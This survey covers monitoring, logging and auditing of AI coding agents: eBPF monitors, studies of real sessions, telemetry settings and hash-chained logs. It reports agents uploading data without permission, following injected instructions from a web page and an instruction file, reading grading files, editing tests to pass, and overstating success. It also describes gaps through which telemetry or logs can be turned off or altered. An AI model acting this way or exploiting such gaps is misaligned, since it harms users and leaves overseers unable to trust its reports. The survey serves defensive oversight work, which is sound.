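*AgentSpy* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent already had the right data on its machine, but it uploaded the data without permission to a public text-sharing site because its browser tool could only cite something with a web address. A system-level record would show a file leaving the machine for a public site, as it would for a theft. The upload was a breach either way, but a security team would respond differently to a stolen credential than to an agent that needed a link.

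A monitor could also record the conversation and match the two records by time, but this can be unreliable. If two subagents run `pytest` within the same second, the system-level record contains two nearly identical processes, and both may descend from the same harness process. Wong and Chen (2026) argue in *ExecWeave* that a wrong match can do more damage than no match, because it attributes one agent's action to another.

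### How AgentSight links a model's reply to its effects

Agents encrypt their traffic with the model provider using the TLS protocol, but the harness first has to pass the plain text to a function in a TLS library. *AgentSight* uses eBPF to attach a probe to that function and another to the one that decrypts replies. It can then record prompts and replies without a gateway or any support from the harness. Other probes record programs, files and network connections, but only for the agent and the processes that descend from it.

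AgentSight uses three clues to decide which reply led to which action:

- **Ancestry:** the process descends from the agent.
- **Timing:** the action follows the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching text:** a command, file name or web address from the reply also appears in the system call.

For the `pytest` run, ancestry and matching text should both work, since the model's reply contains the command. Timing works only if the command starts immediately. If the developer takes 40 seconds to approve it, the run falls far outside the window. Ancestry would then be the main way to link the opening of `invoice.py`, because the model's request to run `pytest` doesn't mention that file.

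These clues are good evidence of causation in a simple session but weaker evidence when several agents work at once, so *AgentSight* goes too far in stating that they "definitively establish causal relationships".

A second language model then reads the combined record and writes an assessment with a confidence score. In one test, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. In another test, the second model detected that an agent was repeating the same failing web search. In a third test, six agents worked on one codebase. The record, 3,153 events after merging, showed that the agents were delaying each other by locking the same files.

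The tests show that the method can work, with an average measured slowdown of 2.9%. They don't show how often the second model would flag an ordinary session, or how often AgentSight links an action to the wrong reply. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, so hidden instructions could mislead it as they misled the agent.

ExecWeave is more cautious. It links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits, normally within three seconds, and it marks every link as inferred. Wong and Chen tested this with artificial event records and found that if the monitor misses the real process but records a similar one, ExecWeave links the command to the wrong process. A much simpler rule that compared only the program's path did just as well on the same tests, so the evidence supports ExecWeave's caution more than its matching method.

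### How AgentLoupe follows delayed effects

AgentSight can't link an effect to the prompt behind it when the effect comes later, through a program that the agent didn't start. Suppose a scheduler starts the billing program every night. The scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent, and the run begins hours after the model's last reply. If the rounding fix makes the program send wrong invoices, neither process ancestry nor timing links them to the developer's prompt.

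Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, solve this by attaching a label to each new prompt and passing it along inside the kernel. For the billing program, it would work roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the developer's prompt to the model, and AgentLoupe gives the harness a numbered label for that prompt.
2. Any process that the harness starts inherits the label.
3. When the harness or one of those processes writes `invoice.py`, AgentLoupe stores the label against the kernel's record of that file.
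4. At night the billing program opens `invoice.py` and receives the label.
5. AgentLoupe attaches the same label to the program's network connections.

An investigator can then search for the label and find both the prompt and the night's connections. AgentLoupe keeps the labels in eBPF maps and doesn't alter the files. Such maps normally stay in memory, so a restart would presumably erase the labels unless something saved them.

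The paper tests two attacks. In one, an agent set up a harmful job that the system's scheduler ran an hour later. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries and traced the job's network connection back to the original request. In the other, one session left a harmful instruction in a file that agents read for guidance, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe recorded 126 entries and linked the two sessions through the file. AgentLoupe added at most 8% to the running time of three ordinary coding tasks.

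Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would have missed both connections. That follows from how AgentSight works, but they leave a direct comparison under the same conditions to future work. They also haven't measured how often AgentLoupe's labels are wrong.

The most likely error is labels spreading too far. A backup program that opens `invoice.py` would also receive the label, and might pass it to every file it writes afterwards. Much of the activity on the machine could soon appear to be the agent's work. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and blocking some transfers between sessions. Users can also exclude noisy files and set labels to expire.

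*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows files and processes in a similar way but never reads the model's traffic. It marks a file when a marked process writes to it, and marks any process that later reads the file. It counts only operations that succeeded, so a refused attempt to read a file creates no link. When a process ends, Agent-Warden also marks its parent, even if no data passed between them. This keeps very short-lived helper programs connected to the agent, but it also creates some links that mean little.

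Agent-Warden could therefore show that the nightly billing program used a file the agent had changed, but not which prompt caused the change. This may suit some companies better, because the monitor doesn't collect the text of prompts.

### Administrator rights and operating systems

Loading an eBPF program normally requires administrator rights or the `CAP_BPF` privilege. A developer on a managed laptop may have neither, in which case the company's IT or security team would have to install the monitor. The agent doesn't need these rights, and if it had administrator rights, it could switch the monitor off. eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, the documentation for a 2026 version of AgentSight, describes a `record` command that runs the probes as administrator and the agent as an ordinary user.

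The best tools are also largely confined to Linux. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) mentions Windows as another system whose kernel can run eBPF programs, but the agent monitors described here use it only on Linux:

| Tool | Linux | macOS and Windows |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpy | system calls and network traffic, inside a virtual machine | not supported directly |
| AgentSight | system events and model traffic through eBPF | reads the agents' own session files |
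| AgentLoupe | system events, model traffic and labels through eBPF | not supported |
| Agent-Warden | processes and files through eBPF | not supported |
| ExecWeave | regular snapshots, or tracing of system calls | regular snapshots |

On a Mac, AgentSight therefore relies on self-reported records. These are weaker evidence than it has on Linux, though its screens may look much the same.

ExecWeave does collect its own evidence on all three systems. It takes a snapshot of the running processes at regular intervals, and a program that starts and ends between two snapshots leaves no trace. Wong and Chen measured this on Linux with 30 runs per setting:

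| How long the program ran (median) | Time between snapshots | Runs in which ExecWeave saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 |

Many `git` commands finish in well under half a second, so ExecWeave could easily miss the commit in the failing-test session. It also receives notices when files change, but these don't identify the process responsible. If the developer and the agent both edit files in the same folder, the notices alone can't distinguish their edits. Wong and Chen haven't yet repeated the measurements on macOS or Windows.

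A company whose developers use Macs could run its agents in a Linux virtual machine and record them there. The record would cover everything the agent did inside the virtual machine but nothing it did elsewhere. For agents that run directly on macOS or Windows, EDR software is probably the more practical source of process records.

### Encrypted traffic and remote services

A `connect` call shows the address a program contacted, but not the data it sent. A connection to GitHub could carry the rounding fix or a stolen key. If GitHub is on the list of allowed hosts, AgentSpy's network rule would treat both as normal, although a separate rule might detect the program reading the key.

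Probes on the TLS library can reveal the text, but the monitor has to find the right function. Many programs share the system's copy of the library, but Claude Code and programs built on Node.js include their own, so a probe on the shared copy records nothing from them. eunomia-bpf's AgentSight searches for the function inside the agent's program file, which works for Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

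AgentSight can't read Cursor's messages by monitoring its TLS functions, because those functions are in a file without the usual labels, a separate helper process is involved, and the messages are in a binary format that AgentSight can't interpret. It reads Cursor's session files instead. Other vendors could make similar changes at any time without meaning to affect monitoring, and a monitor that had been working might then record connections without any text.

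No local monitor covers what happens on another machine. When an agent runs `kubectl`, a kernel monitor on the laptop can show that the program started and connected to a cluster. The cluster then creates or deletes the servers, and only its own logs can show which ones. The same limit applies to remote MCP servers. Wong and Chen note that a local record can show the call and the connection, but not what the tool did with the request. Customers usually can't install either Beacon or a kernel monitor on a vendor's machines.

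An investigator then has to combine the local record with the remote service's logs. The two may share only a time and a credential. If several agents use the same credential, the remote log can't show which of them sent the request.

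## What can the logs show about how agents behave?

A log of the failing-test session is good evidence of what the agent did, weaker evidence of whether the fix worked, and the weakest evidence of why the agent changed the rounding instead of the test.

| Question | Evidence in the log | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | two reads, two test runs, an edit and a commit, each with a result | what the commands did on the machine |
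| Did it work? | `pytest` failed before the edit and passed after it | whether invoices are right in cases that no test covers |
| Why did it do that? | the prompt, the closing message, perhaps some reasoning text | whether that text describes what led to the edit |

A program can count the tool calls in thousands of sessions, but to judge results and causes, researchers usually have a language model read the transcripts. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 100 cases in which a developer had objected to an agent's work, comparing the model's labels with those that two human experts had settled on. The model agreed with the experts in 96% of cases on whether the problem was resolved, 84% on its form, 72% on its cause and 64% on the severity of the damage. Agreement was lowest on severity, probably because the damage often lies outside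 the conversation. The experts themselves had agreed on the cause in only 65% of cases when they worked separately.

### What did the agent do?

*Soei*, an October 2026 preprint by two authors at Intel, tests session logs on real work. It uses all the transcripts of Copilot's agent mode in VS Code from the first author's workstation. They cover 45 sessions between April and October 2026, with 20,577 tool executions. The paper divides the sessions into 2,336 episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 of them.

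A log of edits can be wrong if it records them before they run. The agent requested 3,548 file changes, and 40 of them (1.1%) failed or have no recorded completion. A hook that runs before each tool call would have logged all 40 as if they had happened. Someone who rebuilds an old version of a file by replaying the logged edits would get a wrong version from the first false entry onwards. A record made after the call, such as Claude Code's `tool_result`, avoids this.

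Working out which session built on which is harder. *Soei* looked for sessions that read a file another session had last changed. It found 292 such reads, which connect 24 pairs of sessions, with a median gap of 8.8 days between the change and the read. A simpler rule, which connects two sessions if one starts within ten minutes of the other's end, found only 6 of the 24 pairs. Timing is therefore an unreliable way to trace where a later session got a mistake from. The 24 pairs aren't certain either, because the paper identifies files by path. If the developer had rewritten a file by hand between the two sessions, the connection would be false.

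Once the list of actions is right, a few numbers can summarise it. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, proposes entropy, a measure of how evenly a run spreads over different types of action:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the run's actions that belong to type *i*. The failing-test session has three shell commands, two file reads and one edit, so the shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6:

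$$H=\tfrac12\log_2 2+\tfrac13\log_2 3+\tfrac16\log_2 6\approx 1.46\ \text{bits}$$

A run with only one type of action has an entropy of 0, and the maximum for three types is about 1.58. Arigbabu also applies the formula to whole sequences of steps. This "trajectory entropy" is 0 if an agent takes the same steps every time it repeats a task.

Arigbabu stresses that these measures describe an agent's behaviour but don't show whether it was good. If the agent had changed the test to expect 9.99 instead of fixing the rounding, the session would still have three commands, two reads and one edit, and its entropy would still be 1.46. The entropy also depends on how the log categorises actions. If `git commit` is listed as a separate type from the test runs, the entropy of the original session rises to 1.92, although the agent did nothing different. Two agents' scores are therefore comparable only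 if their actions are categorised in the same way.

A sudden change in entropy, like a jump in cost, could still be a reason to open some transcripts, but there is little evidence on how often this would reveal a real problem. Arigbabu used 72 synthetic runs, which show that the formulas respond to patterns built into the data, and six real runs of an agent that plans courses of study. The real runs used two frameworks but had identical entropies, because both frameworks reported their work through the same five planning steps.

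### What do large samples of real sessions show?

One developer's habits could account for much of what *Soei* found, but several other studies cover more people. Anthropic, which can analyse Claude Code sessions as the vendor, published two of them in 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February and *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* in June. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who had installed the logging tool Entire.io and agreed to publish the results. Tang and colleagues combined an earlier release of that dataset with chat histories that other developers had saved in public repositories.

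| Study | Sample | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | 500,000 Claude Code sessions for some measures, and 998,481 separate tool calls from customers' own agents | late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Anthropic, June | about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people | October 2025 to April 2026 |
| Baumann and colleagues | almost 18,000 sessions from over 700 repositories, about 69% of them Claude Code | eight months to September 2026 |
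| Tang and colleagues | 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, including 5,785 from SWE-chat | September 2024 to April 2026 |

Outside researchers can study the two public datasets, but people who publish their sessions probably leave out confidential work. Anthropic's samples are much larger and cover private projects, but outsiders can't check them. For privacy reasons, even Anthropic's staff can't read most of the underlying sessions.

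In Anthropic's February study, the median Claude Code turn, measured from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic notes that this growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so it probably reflects users' trust and ambition as well as better models.

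Experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions themselves and interrupted the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work. That's plausible, but the log records only the interruptions, not whether the developer was watching during the other 91% of turns. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. If the approval count were repeated today, the results would be difficult to compare with these because Claude Code's interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default.

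The studies disagree about whether Claude Code or its user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, a rate Baumann and colleagues call surprisingly low, and users interrupted in about 4.5%. SWE-chat covers a later period and a narrower group of users, and either could explain the difference. Each study's rates describe one group of users in one period, so a company should measure its own.

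Tool calls from customers' own agents are the least informative data in these studies. Anthropic can't reliably connect a customer's separate requests into a session, so it rated each call alone. It estimated that 73% of calls had a human involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible. The 73% figure is an upper limit, because checks showed that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests. For example, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades agents ordered ever took place.

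### Did anyone check the change?

The simplest evidence that a change works is a check that ran after the last edit. In the failing-test session, that check is the second `pytest` run. *Soei* counts how many of the 893 code-editing episodes lack one.

The share of episodes labelled unverified depends on what counts as a check. The rule-based classifier in *Soei* counts test runs, builds, static checks such as type-checking, runs of the edited script, import checks, requests to a local server and inspections of a page in a browser. Its first version missed many of these and labelled 42.1% of the episodes unverified. After three revisions, the figure was 25.1%. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks that the final version found, so a classifier that looked only for test commands would have badly overstated the share of unverified episodes.

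To correct for the remaining errors, the first author read 30 episodes that the final version had labelled unverified and 30 that it had labelled verified. The labels were right in 25 and 29 of them. Applied to the whole corpus, the correction works like this:

| Label | Episodes | Share truly unverified | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| unverified | 224 | 25/30 | 187 |
| verified | 669 | 1/30 | 22 |
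| Total | 893 | | 209 |

That gives 209 / 893 = 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. The interval is wide because each correction is based on 30 episodes. It accounts only for the classifier's errors in this corpus, not for how other developers or agents might differ. The audits were blind, but the auditor wrote the classifier and had taken part in the sessions, which is another weakness.

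The true rate of untested code could be higher or lower than the measured one. Checks that the developer made by hand, outside the agent, don't appear in the transcript, so some "unverified" changes were probably tested. The prototype also detects that a check ran but not whether it passed. If the second `pytest` run had failed and the agent had then stopped, *Soei* would still have counted the rounding fix as verified. In the other 76.6% of episodes, then, somebody could have known the result, but the code didn't necessarily work.

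*Soei* also looks at the to-do lists that some agents keep while they work. Of 322 items that the agent marked as completed after editing, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the completion mark. This is much higher than the 23.4% for whole episodes, but the two figures are compatible, because an agent that finishes five items and then runs the tests once leaves at least four items without a check of their own, while the episode counts as verified. A ticked item therefore shouldn't be treated as tested work, but the 57.8% is a poor estimate of how much work was never tested. The paper also doesn't correct it for classifier errors.

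### Can a passing run still be a bad one?

On a benchmark, a run succeeds if it passes the tests, so researchers can look at how the agent got there. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,815 runs of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues with tests. The runs used eight models, and 1,136 of them passed.

AgentLens works in four steps:

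1. It labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (bookkeeping). Reading a file counts as exploration before the agent has edited it and as verification afterwards.
2. It merges several passing runs on the same task into a branching map of routes that are known to work, leaving out the run it is about to score.
3. It gives the run a score from 0 to 100, based mostly on how much of a known route it covered and whether it moved forward without going round in circles.
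4. It calls a passing run with a score below 47 a "Lucky Pass".

By this measure, 122 of the passing runs (10.7%) were lucky. The paper sorts them into five groups:

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| repeated attempts until one passed | 42 |
| a partial fix that the tests didn't catch | 41 |
| a short run with no check | 19 |
| an unusual but valid approach | 15 |
| a very long, unfocused search | 5 |

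The 41 partial fixes are the most worrying, because incomplete code still passed the benchmark. The 15 valid approaches arguably don't belong in the table, and without them the rate is 9.4%. The threshold of 47 is also debatable, because it comes from a pilot that used a different score with different weights. In that pilot, a cut-off of about 46 best separated passing runs from failing ones. A slightly higher or lower threshold would change the headline figure.

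*Soei* cites the 10.7% as support for its finding on missing checks. This support is weak, because only the 19 short runs (1.7% of passing runs) are in the group that AgentLens defines by the lack of a check.

The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 18.7% and was especially prone to short runs without a check. It may have been careless, or it may have solved easy issues directly, without needing the steps that other models took. The score would penalise such direct solutions because it compares each run with other successful ones. Similarly, Sahoo and colleagues note that GPT-4o, which ranks last of the eight models by pass rate but third by process score, solved fewer tasks and perhaps easier ones.

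A process score is most useful where a company can't rely on the tests. For instance, it could flag runs in which the agent repeated steps without making progress, so that a reviewer reads those changes first. The system-level recordings in *AgentSpy* showed another kind of bad pass, in which the agent had read the grading files. The AgentLens score isn't designed to detect those.

### How often do real sessions succeed?

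Real work usually has no hidden tests to show whether an agent succeeded, and the success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Anthropic's June study used a classifier to label each transcript by whether the person had achieved their goal. "Verified success" also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Among sessions in which people in software jobs produced code, 34% reached verified success and 89% reached at least partial success.

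Neither figure is the true success rate. Many sessions without hard evidence of success probably went well, because a satisfied developer may just close the terminal. A commit is weak evidence that the code is correct. If an agent changed the billing test to expect 9.99, got a pass and committed the result, the session would show two of Anthropic's signals of success.

Baumann and colleagues had a model rate each session in SWE-chat from 0 to 100. The average score was 73.2, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. They calculated that if one session in ten had been abandoned without a record and deserved a zero, the average would fall to 65.9. With three in ten, it would fall to 51.2. In the same dataset, Claude Code users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts. Sessions can score well despite frequent objections because users often get a usable result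 by correcting the agent.

Developers' objections are themselves evidence of failure, and Tang and colleagues built their study on them. A language model first extracted 29,896 apparent breakdowns from the sessions. A second pass then discarded almost half of these, often because the model had disapproved of something that the developer hadn't minded. That left 16,118 episodes, which can have more than one label:

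| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| misreported the state of its own work | 22.6% |
| wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% |
| went beyond the task | 10.2% |

Misreporting accounts for 22.6% of complaints, or about 3,640 episodes, so closing messages such as "the test now passes" may be wrong. The share of sessions with such an episode is lower, at most 18%, and less if some sessions had several. A separate analysis of SWE-chat by the research group Transluce, which Baumann and colleagues cite, found that agents overstated their success in 1.8% of sessions. The two studies define the problem differently and use different samples, so the gap mostly reflects the lack of an agreed way to count misreporting.

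Relying on complaints also misses the most harmful cases. If an agent falsely reports that the tests pass, the developer may believe it, or she may notice and fix the code herself without saying so. In both cases, Tang and colleagues have no objection to find. To fit long sessions into the model's input, they also cut the text of each agent turn, to 500 characters in the longest sessions.

### Why don't lines, commits and accepted edits measure productivity?

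Agents' telemetry makes it easy to count lines of code, commits and accepted edits. These counts measure activity. The rounding fix changed one line, but an agent that rewrote the whole billing module to fix the same bug might have changed 300. On a chart of lines per developer, the second agent would look far more productive. Commit counts have the same weakness, because an agent can split one change into ten commits.

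An edit can count as accepted because a person approved it or because a rule or a classifier let it through. A team that switches to automatic approval would therefore see its acceptance rate rise even if the code got worse.

Another option is to measure how much of the agent's code survives. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. Developers left out almost 30%, and the agent itself had replaced most of the rest. A count of lines written would therefore overstate what reached the repository by about two thirds. The survival figure also varies between releases of SWE-chat, as Tang and colleagues quote 44% from an earlier one with about 6,000 sessions.

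Survival was higher, at 65.0%, in what Baumann and colleagues call "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code. They point out that the agents may have done better work in these sessions, or the developers may have looked less closely.

Security scans give some reason to suspect the second explanation. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns, on each repository before and after a commit:

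| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | New security findings per 1,000 lines | Median cost per 100 committed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| people only | 25.0% | 0.12 | $1.33 |
| people and agent | 33.9% | 0.15 | $0.92 |
| agent, at least 99% | 41.1% | 0.47 | $2.71 |

The difference in security findings is large, but the three groups may contain different kinds of project. A scanner would probably report more issues in a new web application than in a small change to an old library.

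The overall rate in the same data is 0.13 findings per 1,000 lines, barely above the rate for people alone. If this is total findings divided by total lines, vibe-coded commits can account for no more than about 6% of the lines added, although they make up 41% of the sessions. A few enormous commits by people, perhaps of copied or generated files, would explain this. If so, line totals across these repositories mostly reflect those few commits.

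The cost column is also hard to interpret because it must include lines that people typed: sessions in which people wrote all the code still have a cost per committed line. When a developer and an agent work together, every line she adds makes the agent look cheaper. The column also leaves out the time she spends coding before or after the session.

To find out whether agents make it more productive, a team needs data from outside the log, such as whether anyone used a feature or how many faults customers reported. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code's OpenTelemetry data with productivity measures from GitHub, which can show whether long agent turns go together with more merged work. But GitHub mainly records commits, reviews and merges, which are also measures of activity. Anthropic acknowledges that its June study couldn't measure whether anyone used the code after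 the session or threw it away.

### Can a log show why the agent did something?

If the agent had edited the test to expect 9.99, the tool calls would be the same whether it had concluded that the test was wrong, taken the quickest way to get a passing test, or misunderstood the request.

Labels that appear to give a reason often only describe the action. AgentLens calls its four categories "intent" labels, but it labels every `pytest` run as verification. That would include the first run in the failing-test session, when the agent hadn't changed anything and was still finding out what was wrong. Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of the broken instructions in their data to "instruction-following failure", which mostly restates the problem.

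Explanations of success are uncertain for a similar reason. In Anthropic's June study, 15% of sessions with novice users reached verified success, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions with users of at least intermediate expertise. The comparison adjusts for task type and value, month, subject and whether the user worked in software. But a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went smoothly could therefore make its user look more expert. Expertise probably helps, but it is hard to tell how much from these ratings.

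Many logs leave out the model's reasoning text, which seems the obvious place to look for a motive. Claude Code omits it from its telemetry whatever the settings. OpenAI's API can return reasoning in encrypted form, which a harness can store and send back with the next request but can't read. In SWE-chat, about 6,600 of the almost 18,000 sessions contain reasoning. The model used extended thinking in those sessions, so they may not be typical of the rest.

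Where the reasoning text exists, it is better evidence than the closing message, because the model produced it before the action. It can show what the agent had noticed: if it mentions that the test expects 10.00 and the program returns 9.99, the agent had that information when it edited the test. The text can also show a plan, such as changing the test to make it pass.

It's much riskier to treat the reasoning text as a full account of why the model acted. Like the closing message, the reasoning is model output, and it may omit considerations that affected the next tool call. The model might write that the test looks outdated when it would have made the same edit anyway. An innocent explanation is also weaker evidence than a damaging one. If training has discouraged a model from writing about shortcuts, it might stop mentioning them while still taking them, but it is unlikely to describe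 a shortcut that it isn't considering.

A single log isn't enough to test a suspected reason for an agent's behavior, but an experiment can test it. Researchers could run the failing-test task 20 times unchanged, then 20 more times with a sentence added to the prompt saying that the accountants have confirmed the total of 10.00. Suppose the agent edits the test in 12 of the first 20 runs. If it edits the test in only one of the second 20, a mistaken belief about the test was probably the cause. If it still edits the test in 11, that explanation is probably wrong, even if the agent's reasoning text gives it in every run.

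This requires every run to start from the same state, which the virtual machines in *AgentSpy* provide. After an incident on a developer's laptop, an investigator would first have to rebuild the repository, configuration and conversation as they were, and the vendor may have replaced the model since.

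## How can an organisation tell that a record is complete and unaltered?

On a typical laptop, the agent, its hooks and the local log all share the developer's user account, so an agent with shell access can usually change or delete the log. Elastic's hook script for Cursor, for instance, appends each event to a file on the same machine. An agent told to delete old log files could accidentally remove that record.

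An organisation can use fairly simple mathematics to detect later changes to a record. Events that were never recorded are harder to detect, because the log may still look normal.

### Who controls the settings?

An organisation can deploy managed settings for Claude Code that override the developer's own. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes several ways to deliver them, including from Anthropic's servers, through device-management software, and as a file in a system folder, such as `/etc/claude-code/managed-settings.json` on Linux. Editing that file normally requires administrator rights. Because a developer may have those rights, some companies have their device-management software restore the file on a schedule.

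Delivering settings from Anthropic's servers takes less work but gives weaker protection. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* calls this "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because people on unmanaged devices can bypass it without administrator rights. Some sessions also miss the settings by accident. Claude Code doesn't fetch them if the developer's shell sets a custom `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, so a company that has its developers set up a gateway this way to get better records could lose its central telemetry settings. CI jobs that use an API key from Anthropic's developer console don't receive the settings either, because the key belongs to a separate organisation.

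If the fetch fails, Claude Code uses the last settings it received, or none if it has never received any. An administrator can set `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` to make Claude Code exit instead, but developers then can't start it while Anthropic's server is unreachable.

Managed settings lock only what the administrator includes in them:

| Managed setting | Effect on the developer's own settings |
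|---|---|
| collector address (`OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_ENDPOINT`) | Claude Code removes any separate address for metrics, log events or traces |
| access token (`OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_HEADERS`) | Claude Code removes the developer's collector addresses, so the token can't go elsewhere |
| choice of exporter (`OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER` and the equivalents for metrics and traces) | the developer can't turn off that type of telemetry |

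The last row is easy to overlook. If an administrator sets the address but not the exporters, a developer can still turn off log events or print them to the terminal. A repository can also turn them off. Claude Code ignores a repository's other export settings, but Anthropic notes that it accepts `none` as the exporter unless managed settings, a settings file named on the command line or the launch environment already sets one. A developer who clones an unfamiliar project could therefore work in it without sending any log events.

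Older versions of Claude Code had two further gaps. Before version 2.1.217, a developer's separate address for one type of telemetry took precedence over the organisation's general address, so metrics could reach the organisation's collector while log events went somewhere else. Before version 2.1.251, the address for detailed beta tracing, a debugging feature, could redirect log events and traces even when the organisation had fixed the collector. An administrator can set `requiredMinimumVersion` to 2.1.251 to stop older versions from starting, but this doesn't end sessions already running. Claude Code ignores the setting if its value is invalid.

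A company can accidentally lose records when it manages Claude Code's settings through two sources. Claude Code takes the collector address, the content settings and the log exporter as a group from the highest-ranked managed source that sets any of them. Suppose the file on each laptop contains the address, and an administrator later turns on `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` through Anthropic's servers. The server's settings rank higher, so Claude Code no longer uses the address in the file, and records could stop arriving.

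Developers can also disable hooks they installed in their own configuration, so Langfuse describes tracing through hooks as "telemetry, not enforcement". An organisation can put its logging hook in managed settings instead. It can also set `allowManagedHooksOnly`. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* explains that this setting blocks hooks from user and project settings and most hooks from plugins. It would also block a Langfuse hook that developers had installed themselves, so the organisation should move that hook into managed settings first.

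### Records that go missing without an alert

Even with the right settings, a collector may receive nothing because of a failed login. Some collectors need an access token that changes regularly, which Claude Code can fetch by running a program called the headers helper. By default, the helper runs at startup and every 29 minutes. If it fails, the collector receives nothing from that session until the helper works again. The helper has no effect over gRPC, so a company that switches its telemetry from HTTP to gRPC could lose its login even if the token stays the same. Claude Code writes export errors to its debug log, but only on the developer's machine.

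Other losses affect only part of a record. If an administrator lowers OpenTelemetry's limit on the number of fields in an event, Claude Code's `tool_decision` events lose the subagent's identifier, the permission mode and the classifier's verdict before any other fields. The event still arrives and looks normal. Searches can also miss records that the company has. For example, sessions from the Code tab of Claude's desktop app use the service name `claude-code-desktop`, so a dashboard that shows only `claude-code` omits them.

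Tools that read transcripts may also limit how far back they look. *Soei* tested two such limits on its 45 Copilot sessions. Nineteen sessions lasted more than 24 hours, and six transcripts were larger than 2 MiB. A 2 MiB limit would lose data only from those six transcripts, but *Soei* is inconsistent about how much. It reports that 48.1% of the data lies beyond the limit, but elsewhere gives 48.1% as the six files' share of all the data. If the second description is right, a tool that kept 2 MiB of each file would miss about 32% of the data.

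Claude Code deletes old transcripts and reports the cleanup in a `retention_sweep` event, which gives the number deleted and the retention period. An administrator can use this event to find laptops still using the 30-day default, then set one period for everyone through `cleanupPeriodDays`. A laptop that sends no such event may still be working correctly, because Claude Code can skip the report in short sessions.

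Some activity never enters the log, such as the work of agents that Beacon doesn't support. Langfuse can't trace web-based assistants that have neither hooks nor a telemetry export. According to Langfuse, hooks also can't show which instruction files or skills the harness added to the model's input. If the project's instruction file told the agent to update tests to match the program's output, a hook-based log of the billing session would include the edit to the test but not the instruction that led to it.

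### How hash chains expose changes

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. In a hash chain, each event's hash also depends on the hash before it:

$$h_i=\text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1}\,\|\,e_i)$$

Here *eᵢ* is the new event, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous hash, and ‖ joins the two end to end. Before hashing, the logging program writes the event's fields in a fixed order, because a different order would change the hash.

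Suppose the billing agent changed the test instead of fixing the rounding. The chain for its last three actions might look like this, with invented and much shortened hashes:

```
event                        previous hash   hash
1  edit test_invoice.py      0000            91c4
2  run pytest, passed        91c4            5e0b
3  git commit                5e0b            d27a
```

Someone then changes event 1 to `edit invoice.py`, so the log appears to show a genuine fix. When a verification program recalculates the first hash, it gets 3f88 instead of 91c4 and reports the change. Replacing the stored 91c4 with 3f88 doesn't hide the change, because event 2's hash was calculated from 91c4.

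However, SHA-256 uses no secret key, so anyone who can edit the file can also recalculate all three hashes in a fraction of a second. The new chain is valid but ends in, say, 77d1 instead of d27a. Only someone who has kept the original final hash where the editor can't reach it will notice the difference.

| What happened | Chain alone | Chain and a final hash kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| someone changed event 1 only | detected | detected |
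| someone removed event 3 from the end | not detected | detected |
| someone changed event 1 and rebuilt the chain | not detected | detected |
| the harness never recorded event 1 | not detected | not detected |

The second row matters because the newest events are often the ones somebody wants to hide. The logging tool awdit addresses this problem by keeping the latest hash in a separate file. This protects the log only if the person or agent that can edit the log can't also edit that file.

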